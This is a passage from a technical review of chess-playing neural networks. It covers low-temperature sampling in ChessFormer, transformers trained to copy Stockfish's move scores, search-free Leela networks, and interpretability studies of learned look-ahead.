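| Stockfish level 1 | 1552 | 43% | 19% | 4% |
| Stockfish level 3 | 1842 | 12% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Stockfish level 5 | 2142 | 2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

All three opponents were stronger than the models, so most of the information comes from the games against level 1. A model rated 1500 should score about 57 points in its 300 games, but one rated 1000 should score only about 5. Any rating near 1000 would therefore depend on a few wins and draws.

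Badanin (2026) puts the margin of error for a rating based on 100 games at about ±70 points in *CHSM8*, a report on a chess transformer that follows written descriptions of a playing style. For a model rated 1500, the games against levels 3 and 5 would narrow this to about ±55. The rating of level 1 is uncertain by ±45 points, or ±90 if that figure is a single Glicko-2 deviation, since a 95% interval extends two deviations in each direction. Even with the larger figure, the combined margin is about ±105 points, roughly half of ChessFormer 1300's lead over its cap.

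The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because the games were not fully independent. Badanin notes that two programs that always play their most likely move will repeat the same game. Weakened versions of Stockfish vary their moves, but a ChessFormer at 0.001 plays the same move whenever it reaches the same position.

An error in the rating scale would be more serious. Stockfish's developers warn in their FAQ that Elo ratings need a reference opponent, and that ratings based on different references can't be compared. The reference in this experiment is the Maia bots, whose own ratings are uncertain. The rating of maia1 varies by about 120 points between time controls, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which one they used. In the live study of Allie, Maia performed at only 1251 against people rated 1100, about 200 points below maia1's blitz rating.

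If all the ratings in the experiment were 200 points too high, ChessFormer 1000 would still be 250 to 300 points above its cap, but ChessFormer 1300 would be level with its cap and ChessFormer 1500 would be well below. So the result for the weakest players is fairly secure, while the result for players up to 1300 depends on whether the rating scale is accurate.

It is also unclear how the models would do against people. Tests before Maia showed that a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a person of the same rating, and a model trained on human games might be better or worse at exploiting a person's mistakes than an engine's. The simplest check would be to put the three models on Lichess, as was done with Allie. Maia already provides some evidence of this kind, since maia1 plays well above the people it learned from, and Zhang and colleagues say it was the main inspiration for their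 work.

### Where the gain arises

A low temperature could help a little on every move or a lot on a few. To find out, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001. In each of the roughly 3,820 positions where the model had to move, they also drew 100 moves from it at temperature 1. They define the favor of the low temperature in position x as

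F(x) = (average reward of low-temperature moves) − (average reward of temperature-1 moves),

where the reward is the chance of winning after the move, according to Stockfish. They did the same for a temperature of 0.75. The last three columns of the table show how often the model's move was among the best ones found by Stockfish in one second.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
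|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature raised the average chance of winning by 2.15 points (±0.17), and a temperature of 0.75 gave slightly less than half that gain. The model still played weakly, since a third of its moves at the lowest temperature were outside Stockfish's top five.

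Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from large improvements in relatively few positions. In one of their examples, a queen can capture either a bishop or a rook, but the opponent would then take the queen. As the temperature falls, the model's probability shifts to a safe capture of a pawn with check.

The conclusion is plausible, because weak players often lose games through a single blunder, but the evidence for it is thin. Zhang and colleagues base it on the shape of the distribution, in which the gain exceeds 5 points for some positions, a threshold only a little more than twice the average. They don't report how much of the total gain came from the tenth of positions with the largest gains, which would show how concentrated it was.

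The average also doesn't measure how much the model's results improved. If the gains could be added together, 38 moves at 2.15 points each would raise the expected score by 82 points, which is impossible for a model that should score only about 40% against this opponent. The method comes from a theorem about sequences of decisions, which allows the gains to be added only if each position's value reflects how the temperature-1 model would play from there. Stockfish's estimates are based on much better play. They can show that the low-temperature moves were better, and roughly where, but not how many more games the model won because of them.

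Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the answers. This shows that sharpening the probabilities can make a model more accurate. It does not show that the models became better than their sources, because the study did not compare them with the people who wrote the training texts.

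The ChessFormer paper says that people worried about superintelligent AI might cite its chess result. It describes the result as "just denoising of errors", which is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The chess data fit this description. ChessFormer 1000 became a player of roughly average strength for Lichess, and the better moves it plays in the published examples are ones that many people would find.

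### Why the 1500 model did not surpass its players

Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed because its training games lacked diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes many random errors, so removing the errors leaves play at about 1500. The same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

To measure diversity, they calculated how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in a position:

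H(x) = −Σ_y f(y | x)·log₂ f(y | x) / log₂ |Y|,

where f(y | x) is the share of players who chose move y in position x, and |Y| is the number of legal moves. This normalized entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. With 30 legal moves, of which players choose three in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.26. If the proportions change to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, it falls to 0.18.

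The calculation needs many recorded moves from the same position. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled a million games from each training set and kept only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left about 3,000 positions per set. The average entropy was highest for the games capped at 1000 and lowest for those capped at 1500, as they had predicted.

This only weakly supports their explanation. Stronger players agree more often on good moves, so entropy would probably fall as the cap rises whatever the reason for the model's failure. The measure also leaves out most of the middlegame and includes many opening positions where several moves are equally good, so variety there reflects players' tastes more than their mistakes.

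The theory requires the best move to be the most popular one, and even a perfect measurement of entropy wouldn't show whether it is. In the example with proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.26 whether the most popular move is the best one or a blunder. The theory doesn't strictly require diversity among players, since it also allows a model to surpass a single player whose errors are random.

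Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of training-set diversity on its own. They could have trained one model on games by a few hundred players rated below 1000 and another on the same number of games by many thousands of such players. If the second model played much better at low temperature, diversity would be a more convincing explanation.

Alternatively, the models' shared size and design may limit their strength, since all three ended up near 1500 despite caps that differ by 500 points. A small network that works out the position from the text of the game may lose track of pieces or miss simple threats, however good its training games are. Training a network of the same size on games capped at 2000 would help test this. If it also ended up near 1500, the limit would lie in the network. If it played much better but remained below 2000, something about the stronger players would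 have to explain the shortfall.

The third explanation is the most relevant to planning. Players rated 1500 may lose fewer games to scattered blunders and more to lines that most of their peers would also fail to calculate. Voting can't correct these shared errors, but looking ahead could. The Maia bots' ratings also fit this explanation, but a ceiling set by network size would produce the same pattern, and the ChessFormer experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

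### Shared blunders and later tests

A later study of Maia-2, *Playing Dumb*, shows how common shared blunders are. It searched Lichess games for positions where Maia-2 predicts an inferior move at low rating settings and Stockfish's choice at higher ones, and found 2.28 million. In about half of them (1.15 million), the move predicted at the lowest setting was a blunder that reduced the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

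Lowering the temperature at that setting would make Maia-2 play these blunders more often. If ChessFormer 1000 learned similar probabilities from similar players, it would make many of these mistakes at any low temperature. The dataset doesn't record how often such positions arise in a typical game, so it can't be used to measure how much these mistakes weaken a model's play.

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to retrain the ChessFormer models. The only independent test found is a match in *CHSM8* between the released ChessFormer 1500 and Badanin's network. Badanin's network has 210 million parameters and learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games by players rated 1800 or more. It won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7, which corresponds to a lead of 363 rating points (95% interval 309 to 434).

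Badanin's network rated 1837 in games against a strength-limited Stockfish, so subtracting 363 would put ChessFormer 1500 at about 1474. This seems to agree with the original result, but the two scales have different origins. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) reproduces the note in which a Stockfish developer introduced the rating setting that Badanin used. The developer tied the setting to an outside list of engine ratings and called the link "a bit weak", since two engines 300 points apart on the list were only 200 apart in the developer's tournament. The match also involved only the model that had failed to surpass the players it was trained on, so it can't confirm or refute the claims about the other two models.

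Abreu and colleagues tested the role of diversity more directly outside chess, in the experiments with invented facts. They varied the number of simulated experts while keeping the training text fixed at 10 million samples. Adding experts therefore made the errors more varied without adding data or making any expert more knowledgeable, and with enough experts the model surpassed them all.

This controlled comparison, of a kind the chess study lacks, supports the general mechanism. But Abreu and colleagues built independent errors into their data, while chess players' errors are partly shared, so the result doesn't show that a lack of diversity held back ChessFormer 1500.

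Low-temperature sampling also has a limit, because it can't improve a model that already plays its most probable move. If the model ranks the best move second, greedy play will never choose it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) tries to overcome this limit with a Leela network that is built on the 2026 Chessformer design and learned by imitating the results of tree search. It trains the network further on the outcomes of games, in the hope that the network will rank good moves first. Any improvement would come from new information about which moves win, whereas ChessFormer 1000 improved without learning anything new after it was trained to imitate people.

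## Networks trained to copy search engines

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on Stockfish 16's evaluations and then had them play without search. We know how much calculation produced those evaluations, but nobody knows how much lies behind the human moves that Maia, Allie and the ChessFormers learned from.

### Fifteen billion scores

ChessBench is a dataset of about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. For each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion scores, or about 29 per position. The training did not use the moves people chose in the games.

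Stockfish gives its evaluation c in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers turned this into a winning chance in percent with a formula from Lichess:

w = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·c)).

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a network trained to predict the scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to moves. Each score is converted to a win percentage, so a lead of one pawn becomes 59% and a lead of three pawns 75%. The range from 0 to 100% is divided into 128 equal bins, and the network learns to predict, from a position and a move, which bin Stockfish's score falls into. To play, the program runs the network once for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest expected score. It compares about 30 moves but never tries out a reply, so this is not explicit search.

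A human-move predictor learns from much less informative data than Stockfish's labels, because a game record gives it only one noisy choice per position. In the smothered-mate position where the queen sacrifice fails, a human game shows only whether one player tried the sacrifice. Stockfish's labels score the sacrifice very low and also rate every alternative, so they cover moves that hardly anyone plays, including the rare blunders that lose games for Maia and Allie.

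The scores are somewhat noisy because Stockfish had so little time, but disagreement between players doesn't limit how accurately a network can copy Stockfish. A network's shortfall against Stockfish is therefore easier to interpret than a human-move predictor's failure to reach 100% accuracy.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested how much the scores help by training three small networks on 40 million examples each and having them play one another. The network that learned only Stockfish's best move finished 252 rating points below the one that learned scores for moves and 264 below the one that learned scores for positions. The researchers think the best-move network did worse because its labels leave out so much information. Some of the difference may also come from how the networks play, because the best-move network runs once per turn and the others run once per legal move.

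### Paying for the search in advance

Training a network to copy Stockfish amortizes the engine's search on a large scale. Making the labels took the equivalent of one copy of Stockfish running for 8,864 days, or about 24 years. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, takes 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to score all the moves in a position. At those speeds, the network would have to play about 520 million moves to save as much time as making the labels took, not counting the time spent training it.

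Giving Stockfish more time to label each move did not help. A 9-million-parameter network trained on a smaller set of games solved 84.0% of a set of puzzles when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move, and 83.3% when it had half a second. The small network apparently could not make use of the better judgements, though a larger one might.

### How strong the copies are

The table shows the results of a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs, along with ratings from games against other bots on Lichess. The last column gives the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles in which the program found every move of the solution.

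| Program | Tournament rating | Rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

The largest network is 412 Elo points below the Stockfish version that made its labels, so it should score about 8.5% against that version. It also fails 23 times as many puzzles. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points in the tournament, but doubling the size again added only 40. Badanin rated the same three networks against Stockfish on a different scale and got 2403, 2584 and 2505, with the middle-sized network highest, so it is doubtful that the last doubling helped.

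The version of Stockfish used for labelling was far from full strength because it had to spend equal time on every move, however bad. When Stockfish had about the same total time, 1.5 seconds, for the whole position, it could concentrate on the promising moves and was rated 2935. It is stronger still with more time. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a rating of 3652 for Stockfish from an engine list, but that rating is not on a scale comparable with the tournament's.

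The 270-million-parameter network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people, nearly 600 points above its rating against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions while bots play on, bots punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings are poorly aligned.

The second explanation must account for part of the gap. Stockfish is much stronger than the network, yet its rating of 2713 against bots is lower than the network's 2895 against people. If Stockfish would be rated at least as high as the network against people, then its rating against bots is at least 180 points lower than its rating against people would be.

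On Lichess, the network also had help from Stockfish in winning positions. The network's training labels scored every forced mate as 100%, so it could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five and sometimes switched between winning plans. If the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice. This probably turned some draws into wins, but it can't explain how the network reached winning positions.

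Ruoss and colleagues call the result grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* does not use the term, because the evidence behind that claim for search-free networks comes from online blitz and games between engines. The only other evidence it found is a five-game match in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which a Leela network without search won every game against a person rated above 2100. None of these networks has played slow games against grandmasters.

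### Mistakes that a short search would catch

Strong players who studied the 270-million-parameter network's games found that most of its losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder in the game. In one game, its bishop captured a pawn on h3. White pushed a pawn to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened the queen's line to it, and the queen took the bishop. A search of a few half-moves would have found that the capture lost the bishop.

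In another game, the network chose to capture a knight with its rook and rated its own position as better. Stockfish preferred the opponent's position, and by the network's next turn its evaluation agreed with Stockfish's. It had needed to reach the position on the board to evaluate it correctly, whereas a search would have examined that position in advance. (The network won anyway.)

*Beyond Search-Imitation* tested a Leela network on positions with a forced mate in one to five moves and found that its accuracy fell as the mates got longer. The network solved 99.9% of the mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

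Longer puzzles also give a network more chances to go wrong, but the network seems to find even the first move less often as mates get longer. If the position left after the first move of a mate in five is as hard as a typical mate in four, the network finds that first move only about 75% of the time (58.0/77.2). The same reasoning gives about 99% for the first move of a mate in two. We would expect this decline if a single pass can do only a limited amount of calculation. It would also fit a network that relies on patterns, since any particular long mate is rarer in the training games than a short one.

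### Leela without search

Leela's networks learn from a different search. Like AlphaZero's network, they learn to predict how the tree search divided its visits among the moves and how the game ended. *Chessformer* describes Leela-CF, a 191-million-parameter network with the same basic design as Maia-3. It learned from stored games in which a smaller network had examined 600 positions per move.

Leela-CF rates 2374 when it plays its policy's first choice after a single pass, and 2466 when it evaluates the position after each legal move and chooses the best. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, which has 270 million parameters, rates 2299 on the same scale. *Chessformer* estimates that the single-pass version of Leela-CF uses less than a fiftieth of that network's computation. The two networks solve about the same share of puzzles, 93.5% and 94.2% in this test.

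An older convolutional Leela network of similar size reaches only 2096 and 2168, so how much a network can learn from a search seems to depend heavily on its design, although the two networks may also have been trained differently.

Leela's approach also does the search in advance, while generating the training data. Monroe trained an earlier network, which reached a rating of 2347 with one forward pass per move, on 500 million stored games of about 200 positions each. The search that produced those games examined 600 positions per move, or up to 60 trillion in total.

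Monroe also gives examples in which the network judges a position better than a search engine. In one game, Leela had built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break down. The network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish, after searching 11 billion positions, still rated its own advantage at seven pawns. Stockfish could not search far enough ahead to show that no progress was possible, while the network had learned from the results of complete games.

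A second example resembles the test proposed earlier with two versions of the smothered mate. Black can trap a white rook on b3 by advancing a pawn to b4, as long as a white pawn on b2 blocks the rook's retreat. The network gave this move a probability of 37%, which fell to less than 5% when the researchers removed the b2 pawn. The network's choice therefore depended on the pawn that makes the trap work. But one handpicked pair of positions can't show how reliably this happens, or whether the network calculates the trap or recognizes it.

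### Training past the search's output

*Beyond Search-Imitation* gives two reasons why copying a search may prepare a network poorly for playing without one. The visit shares record how much of the search went to each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that won't search. The training games were also played with search, so the network alone will reach positions that are rare in its training data.

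To correct this, the researchers had the released Leela network, which matches Leela-CF in size and puzzle accuracy, play against itself without search. They adjusted its policy towards moves that improved its expected result. To stop it from settling on a few moves too early, they added the penalty

β·KL(p‖y),

where p is the original policy, y is the new one, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the same measure of distance as in the formula for tree search.

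After 2,000 training steps, puzzle accuracy in one version rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. Playing strength hardly changed. The best version with this penalty gained 17 points (±8), and some of that gain was probably luck, since this version was the best of many settings.

The new training mostly promoted moves that the original network had almost ranked first. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the positions it got wrong, and training corrected 29% of these. Training corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the right move a probability below 5%. A tree search can in principle find such a move by exploring it and discovering that it wins.

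The researchers also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, the highest share in the study, but lost 258 rating points and scored about 22% against the original. High puzzle accuracy, including the 95.4% reported for the network trained on Stockfish's scores, is therefore weak evidence that a search-free network plays well.

### Unusual positions

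A search engine applies the same procedure to any legal position, but a trained network's play depends on how closely the position resembles its training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network on ChessBench using only Stockfish's best moves. They first removed from the training data all positions where one side had extra pieces from pawn promotion, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these positions and on stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

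| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights, with 2 to 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of how the pieces move clearly carried over to new positions, but its ability to choose good moves carried over less well. Its low agreement with Stockfish in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, is partly misleading because many opening moves are about equally good. On puzzles, which usually have a single solution, the network matched Stockfish's move in 67.7% of the unusual positions and 70.5% of the ordinary ones.

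Whole games give a better idea of how much strength the network loses in Chess960. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, its relative rating was 198 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. On Lichess, however, its rating was 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard bullet. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so the shuffled starting position hurts both sides. Lichess also rates each variant in a separate pool, so the two figures are hard to compare.

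This network was already a weak player, and training on scores might have made it more adaptable. But Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network did learn from scores, and its rating against bots still fell from 2054 to 1539 in Chess960. The amortization view predicts such lapses in unusual positions.

### How much search still adds

A network that doesn't search can evidently copy strong play, but comparing different programs only roughly measures what the copy lacks. Running the same network with and without search gives a cleaner comparison. Ruoss and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and with a convolutional Leela network. The value version evaluates the position after each legal move.

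| Network | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, even compared with the better search-free version of each. Search is not always slow. Leela took 116 milliseconds per move with 400 rollouts, only about twice as long as the 270-million-parameter network, which plays 559 points worse.

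Better networks may narrow the gap between playing with and without search. Leela-CF is nearly 300 points stronger than the older convolutional network when both play without search, but swapping it into the full engine added only a little over 100 points. This comparison is uncertain because the tests used different conditions and because top engines draw many of their games, which shrinks the rating differences between them.

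Adding layers may not be enough to match Stockfish. Among small networks with the same number of parameters, Ruoss and colleagues found that puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32. They say it is unclear whether larger networks would close the gap or whether this requires new designs.

The gap may matter less for predicting people, who play far below Stockfish's level. In Badanin's tests against Stockfish, Maia-3 and Allie 2.0 had ratings between 2230 and 2580, while Ruoss and colleagues' three networks had ratings between 2403 and 2584. Networks that predict human moves can therefore come close to the strength of networks trained on billions of engine scores, and perhaps match it.

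## Looking inside chess networks for look-ahead

Several groups have studied the activations inside chess networks, mostly Leela, and have found that information about future moves affects which move the network chooses now. They looked inside because playing strength and accuracy can't show whether a network looks ahead within a single pass.

A network can look ahead along a single line, for example from a sacrifice to the mate that follows. To search internally, it would also have to follow alternative lines and choose between them based on where they lead. There is much better evidence for look-ahead along one line than for internal search.

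### Choosing puzzles that need calculation

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy of a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Like Maia-3, it has one token per square and scores each move from the tokens of the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

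They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They counted in half-moves, so the player's move is the first, the opponent's reply the second and the player's follow-up the third. To remove puzzles that simple patterns can solve, they used a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the tiny network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, or less than 50% to the opponent's expected reply. They also discarded puzzles that the large network failed, because nobody would know which line to look for inside it. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

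This selection makes look-ahead easier to detect, but it also means the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there.

### A knight sacrifice, square by square

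In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black can only capture it with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file in front of the black king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives mate.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out where the network stores the information it needs. They first made an altered version of each position by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving one other piece. From a few hundred candidates, they chose an alteration that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but hardly affected the tiny network. The pairs resemble the two versions of the smothered mate. In the knight puzzle, the altered position differs on h6, between h4 and the black king, where a piece would block the mate.

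They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced the numbers for one square after one layer with those from the altered position. If this made the probability of the correct move fall sharply, the network needed the information stored at that square in that layer.

In the knight puzzle, the important information moves from square to square through the layers. Replacing the numbers for h6, the blocking square, does the most damage in the early layers because the two positions differ there. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, the mating square, where the rook will land two half-moves later. In the late layers it is g6, where the knight lands and where the network reads off the score of the knight move it has to choose.

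The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the damage in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third half-move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding control, they selected the most damaging square separately for each puzzle from the 61 squares other than the altered one and the two landing squares. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% only to 37%.

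The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect when it differed from the square of the first move. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles for the network to need much information about it.

### Attention from later moves to earlier ones

Jenner and colleagues next looked for the route the information takes. Each of the network's 360 attention heads has 4,096 links, one for each ordered pair of squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, mattered far more than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its strongest link carried information from the square where the third half-move lands to the square where the first lands, for example from h4 to g6.

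Setting that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached yet. The researchers inspected attention patterns and identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. For puzzles that continue beyond the third half-move, they cut the links leading out of that move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would arrive there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the links in heads for other kinds of piece, or the links from a random square, had little effect.

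### Reading out the third half-move

The third line of evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's internal numbers. After a given layer, let h_y be the numbers for square y and h₁ those for the landing square of the first move. The probe predicts that the third half-move will land on square y with a probability proportional to

exp((U h_y)·(V h₁)),

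where U and V are learned matrices. The formula imitates the way an attention head links two squares. The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

The probe found the landing square in 92% of cases after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. The control shows that the probe didn't compute the square entirely on its own. But it doesn't show that the network uses the information, because a probe might be able to predict the next move from a good representation of threats and piece movements. The patching and attention experiments are more convincing because they changed the network's output.

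Even a network that had merely learned a pattern, such as "sacrifice the knight on g6 if a rook can reach h4", would be looking ahead internally in the sense used here. To apply the pattern, it would have to bring information about h4 to g6, and so would represent a later move and use it to choose the present one. It is harder to tell whether the network has a general procedure for following a line of moves or many special ones for familiar kinds of sacrifice.

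The results give some reason to suspect that the network uses special procedures. In the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, every effect was weaker. In those puzzles, the link from the third half-move to the first in head L12H12 also mattered less than the head's other links combined. Jenner and colleagues say they cannot describe the network's algorithm precisely.

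### How far the look-ahead reaches

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated the tests on longer lines in the same network, sorting the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The landing square of the fifth half-move had a strong effect when the player made two sacrifices in a row and the opponent immediately captured each piece. It had almost no effect when the fifth half-move captured a piece that had just moved.

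The seventh half-move, which is the player's fourth move, seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its landing square had a small effect in most of the groups, and a probe found the square only slightly more often in the trained network than in a random one. The evidence is much firmer for the third and fifth half-moves, though Cruz describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead. Such a limit may help explain why Leela without search solves fewer forced mates as the mates get longer.

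Cruz also found signs of a more general mechanism. L12H12 carries information back from both the third and fifth half-moves, and it responds similarly to a sacrifice followed by a capture wherever this occurs in the line. But L12H12 matters most in puzzles where the line ends in mate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in long lines that don't. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

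### Whether the network compares lines

Jenner and colleagues tested only the winning line, so their results don't show whether the network searches internally. To test for search, Cruz needed puzzles in which the network gave substantial probability to two different lines. Both first moves had to have a probability of at least 30%, and each move that followed had to have at least 70%. The landing squares also had to be distinct enough to tell the lines apart. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met these criteria.

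Patching the landing square of the third half-move in either of the two lines often raised the odds of the first move in the other. This suggests that the network represents later moves in both lines. The effects were small, though, and each group of puzzles in the main results contained between 36 and 111 examples.

The result is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50%, and patching lowers the raw score of B by 0.5. The probability of A then rises to 62%, even though its raw score hasn't changed.

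*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* provides further evidence that Leela mostly handles candidate moves separately. The researchers approximated each layer of a newer Leela network with 16,384 features for attention and another 16,384 for the rest of the layer, with only 30 of each kind active on any square. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as "squares our bishop can reach". For each of the two most probable moves in a position, the researchers listed the 100 features that affected it most. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of the distinct features in the two lists. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, they shared only about three.

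In those positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, but features for the rival move by only 2%. Part of this separation probably comes from the network's design, which scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends.

The network may therefore follow two lines side by side and compare them only at the end, when it turns the scores into probabilities. That would be a limited form of search, since the choice would depend on where both lines lead. None of these experiments shows the network dropping a line after finding a refutation or devoting more computation to a promising one, as tree search does.

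The same study examines a combination with the moves from the earlier example, a knight check on g6 and then rook to h4. Features for a rook attack were active on h4 before the knight moved, and other features carried this information to g6. The researchers also found a feature for Black's h-pawn guarding g6. These findings support the earlier result with a different method and a newer network, but they come from a single case.

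### Solutions that the network drops

A network may find the right move by looking ahead and still play another one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the intermediate layers of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had used. They switched off all the layers after a chosen one and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This gave them a playable policy for every layer, numbered from 0 to 14.

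| Last active layer | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (complete network) | 2268 |

About half of the final rating appears in the last three layers, starting with the one that contains L12H12. We would expect this if look-ahead contributes a lot to the network's strength. But earlier layers may also hold useful information in a form that the scoring part can't use.

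Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The line ended in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those were mates in two.

An intermediate layer could sometimes find the right move by chance, so the look-ahead tests were repeated on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third half-move again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of cases, the link in attention head L12H12 that carries information back from that square mattered more than the head's other 4,095 links combined. A probe identified the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate in two, cutting that link lowered the probability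 of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead still supported a move that the network ranked far down its list.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When they shifted the network's internal state after layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, far more than it did with random shifts.

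This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the shift did more than recover solutions the network had already found. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shifted network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Sacrifices and attacks are often the right moves in puzzles, so a network that plays more boldly will solve more puzzles whether or not it has looked ahead. The shift led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved.

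The training targets don't explain the failures. When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received an average of 93.1% of the visits, so a network that matched its targets would have played it. The researchers suggest that such positions are rare in training and that the network applies a habit to them that works in most games.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a similar failure in the newer network. White can give mate in one by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network slightly prefers a pawn capture on g7. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection with the mate, makes the network choose the mate. Switching off the feature that detects that pawn has almost the same effect.

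| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Pawn feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The researchers think the pawn makes White's position look so secure that the network plays too cautiously. A search program would have found this mate by looking one half-move ahead. The network's look-ahead is only one influence on its choice of move, and others can outweigh it even when the line is very short.

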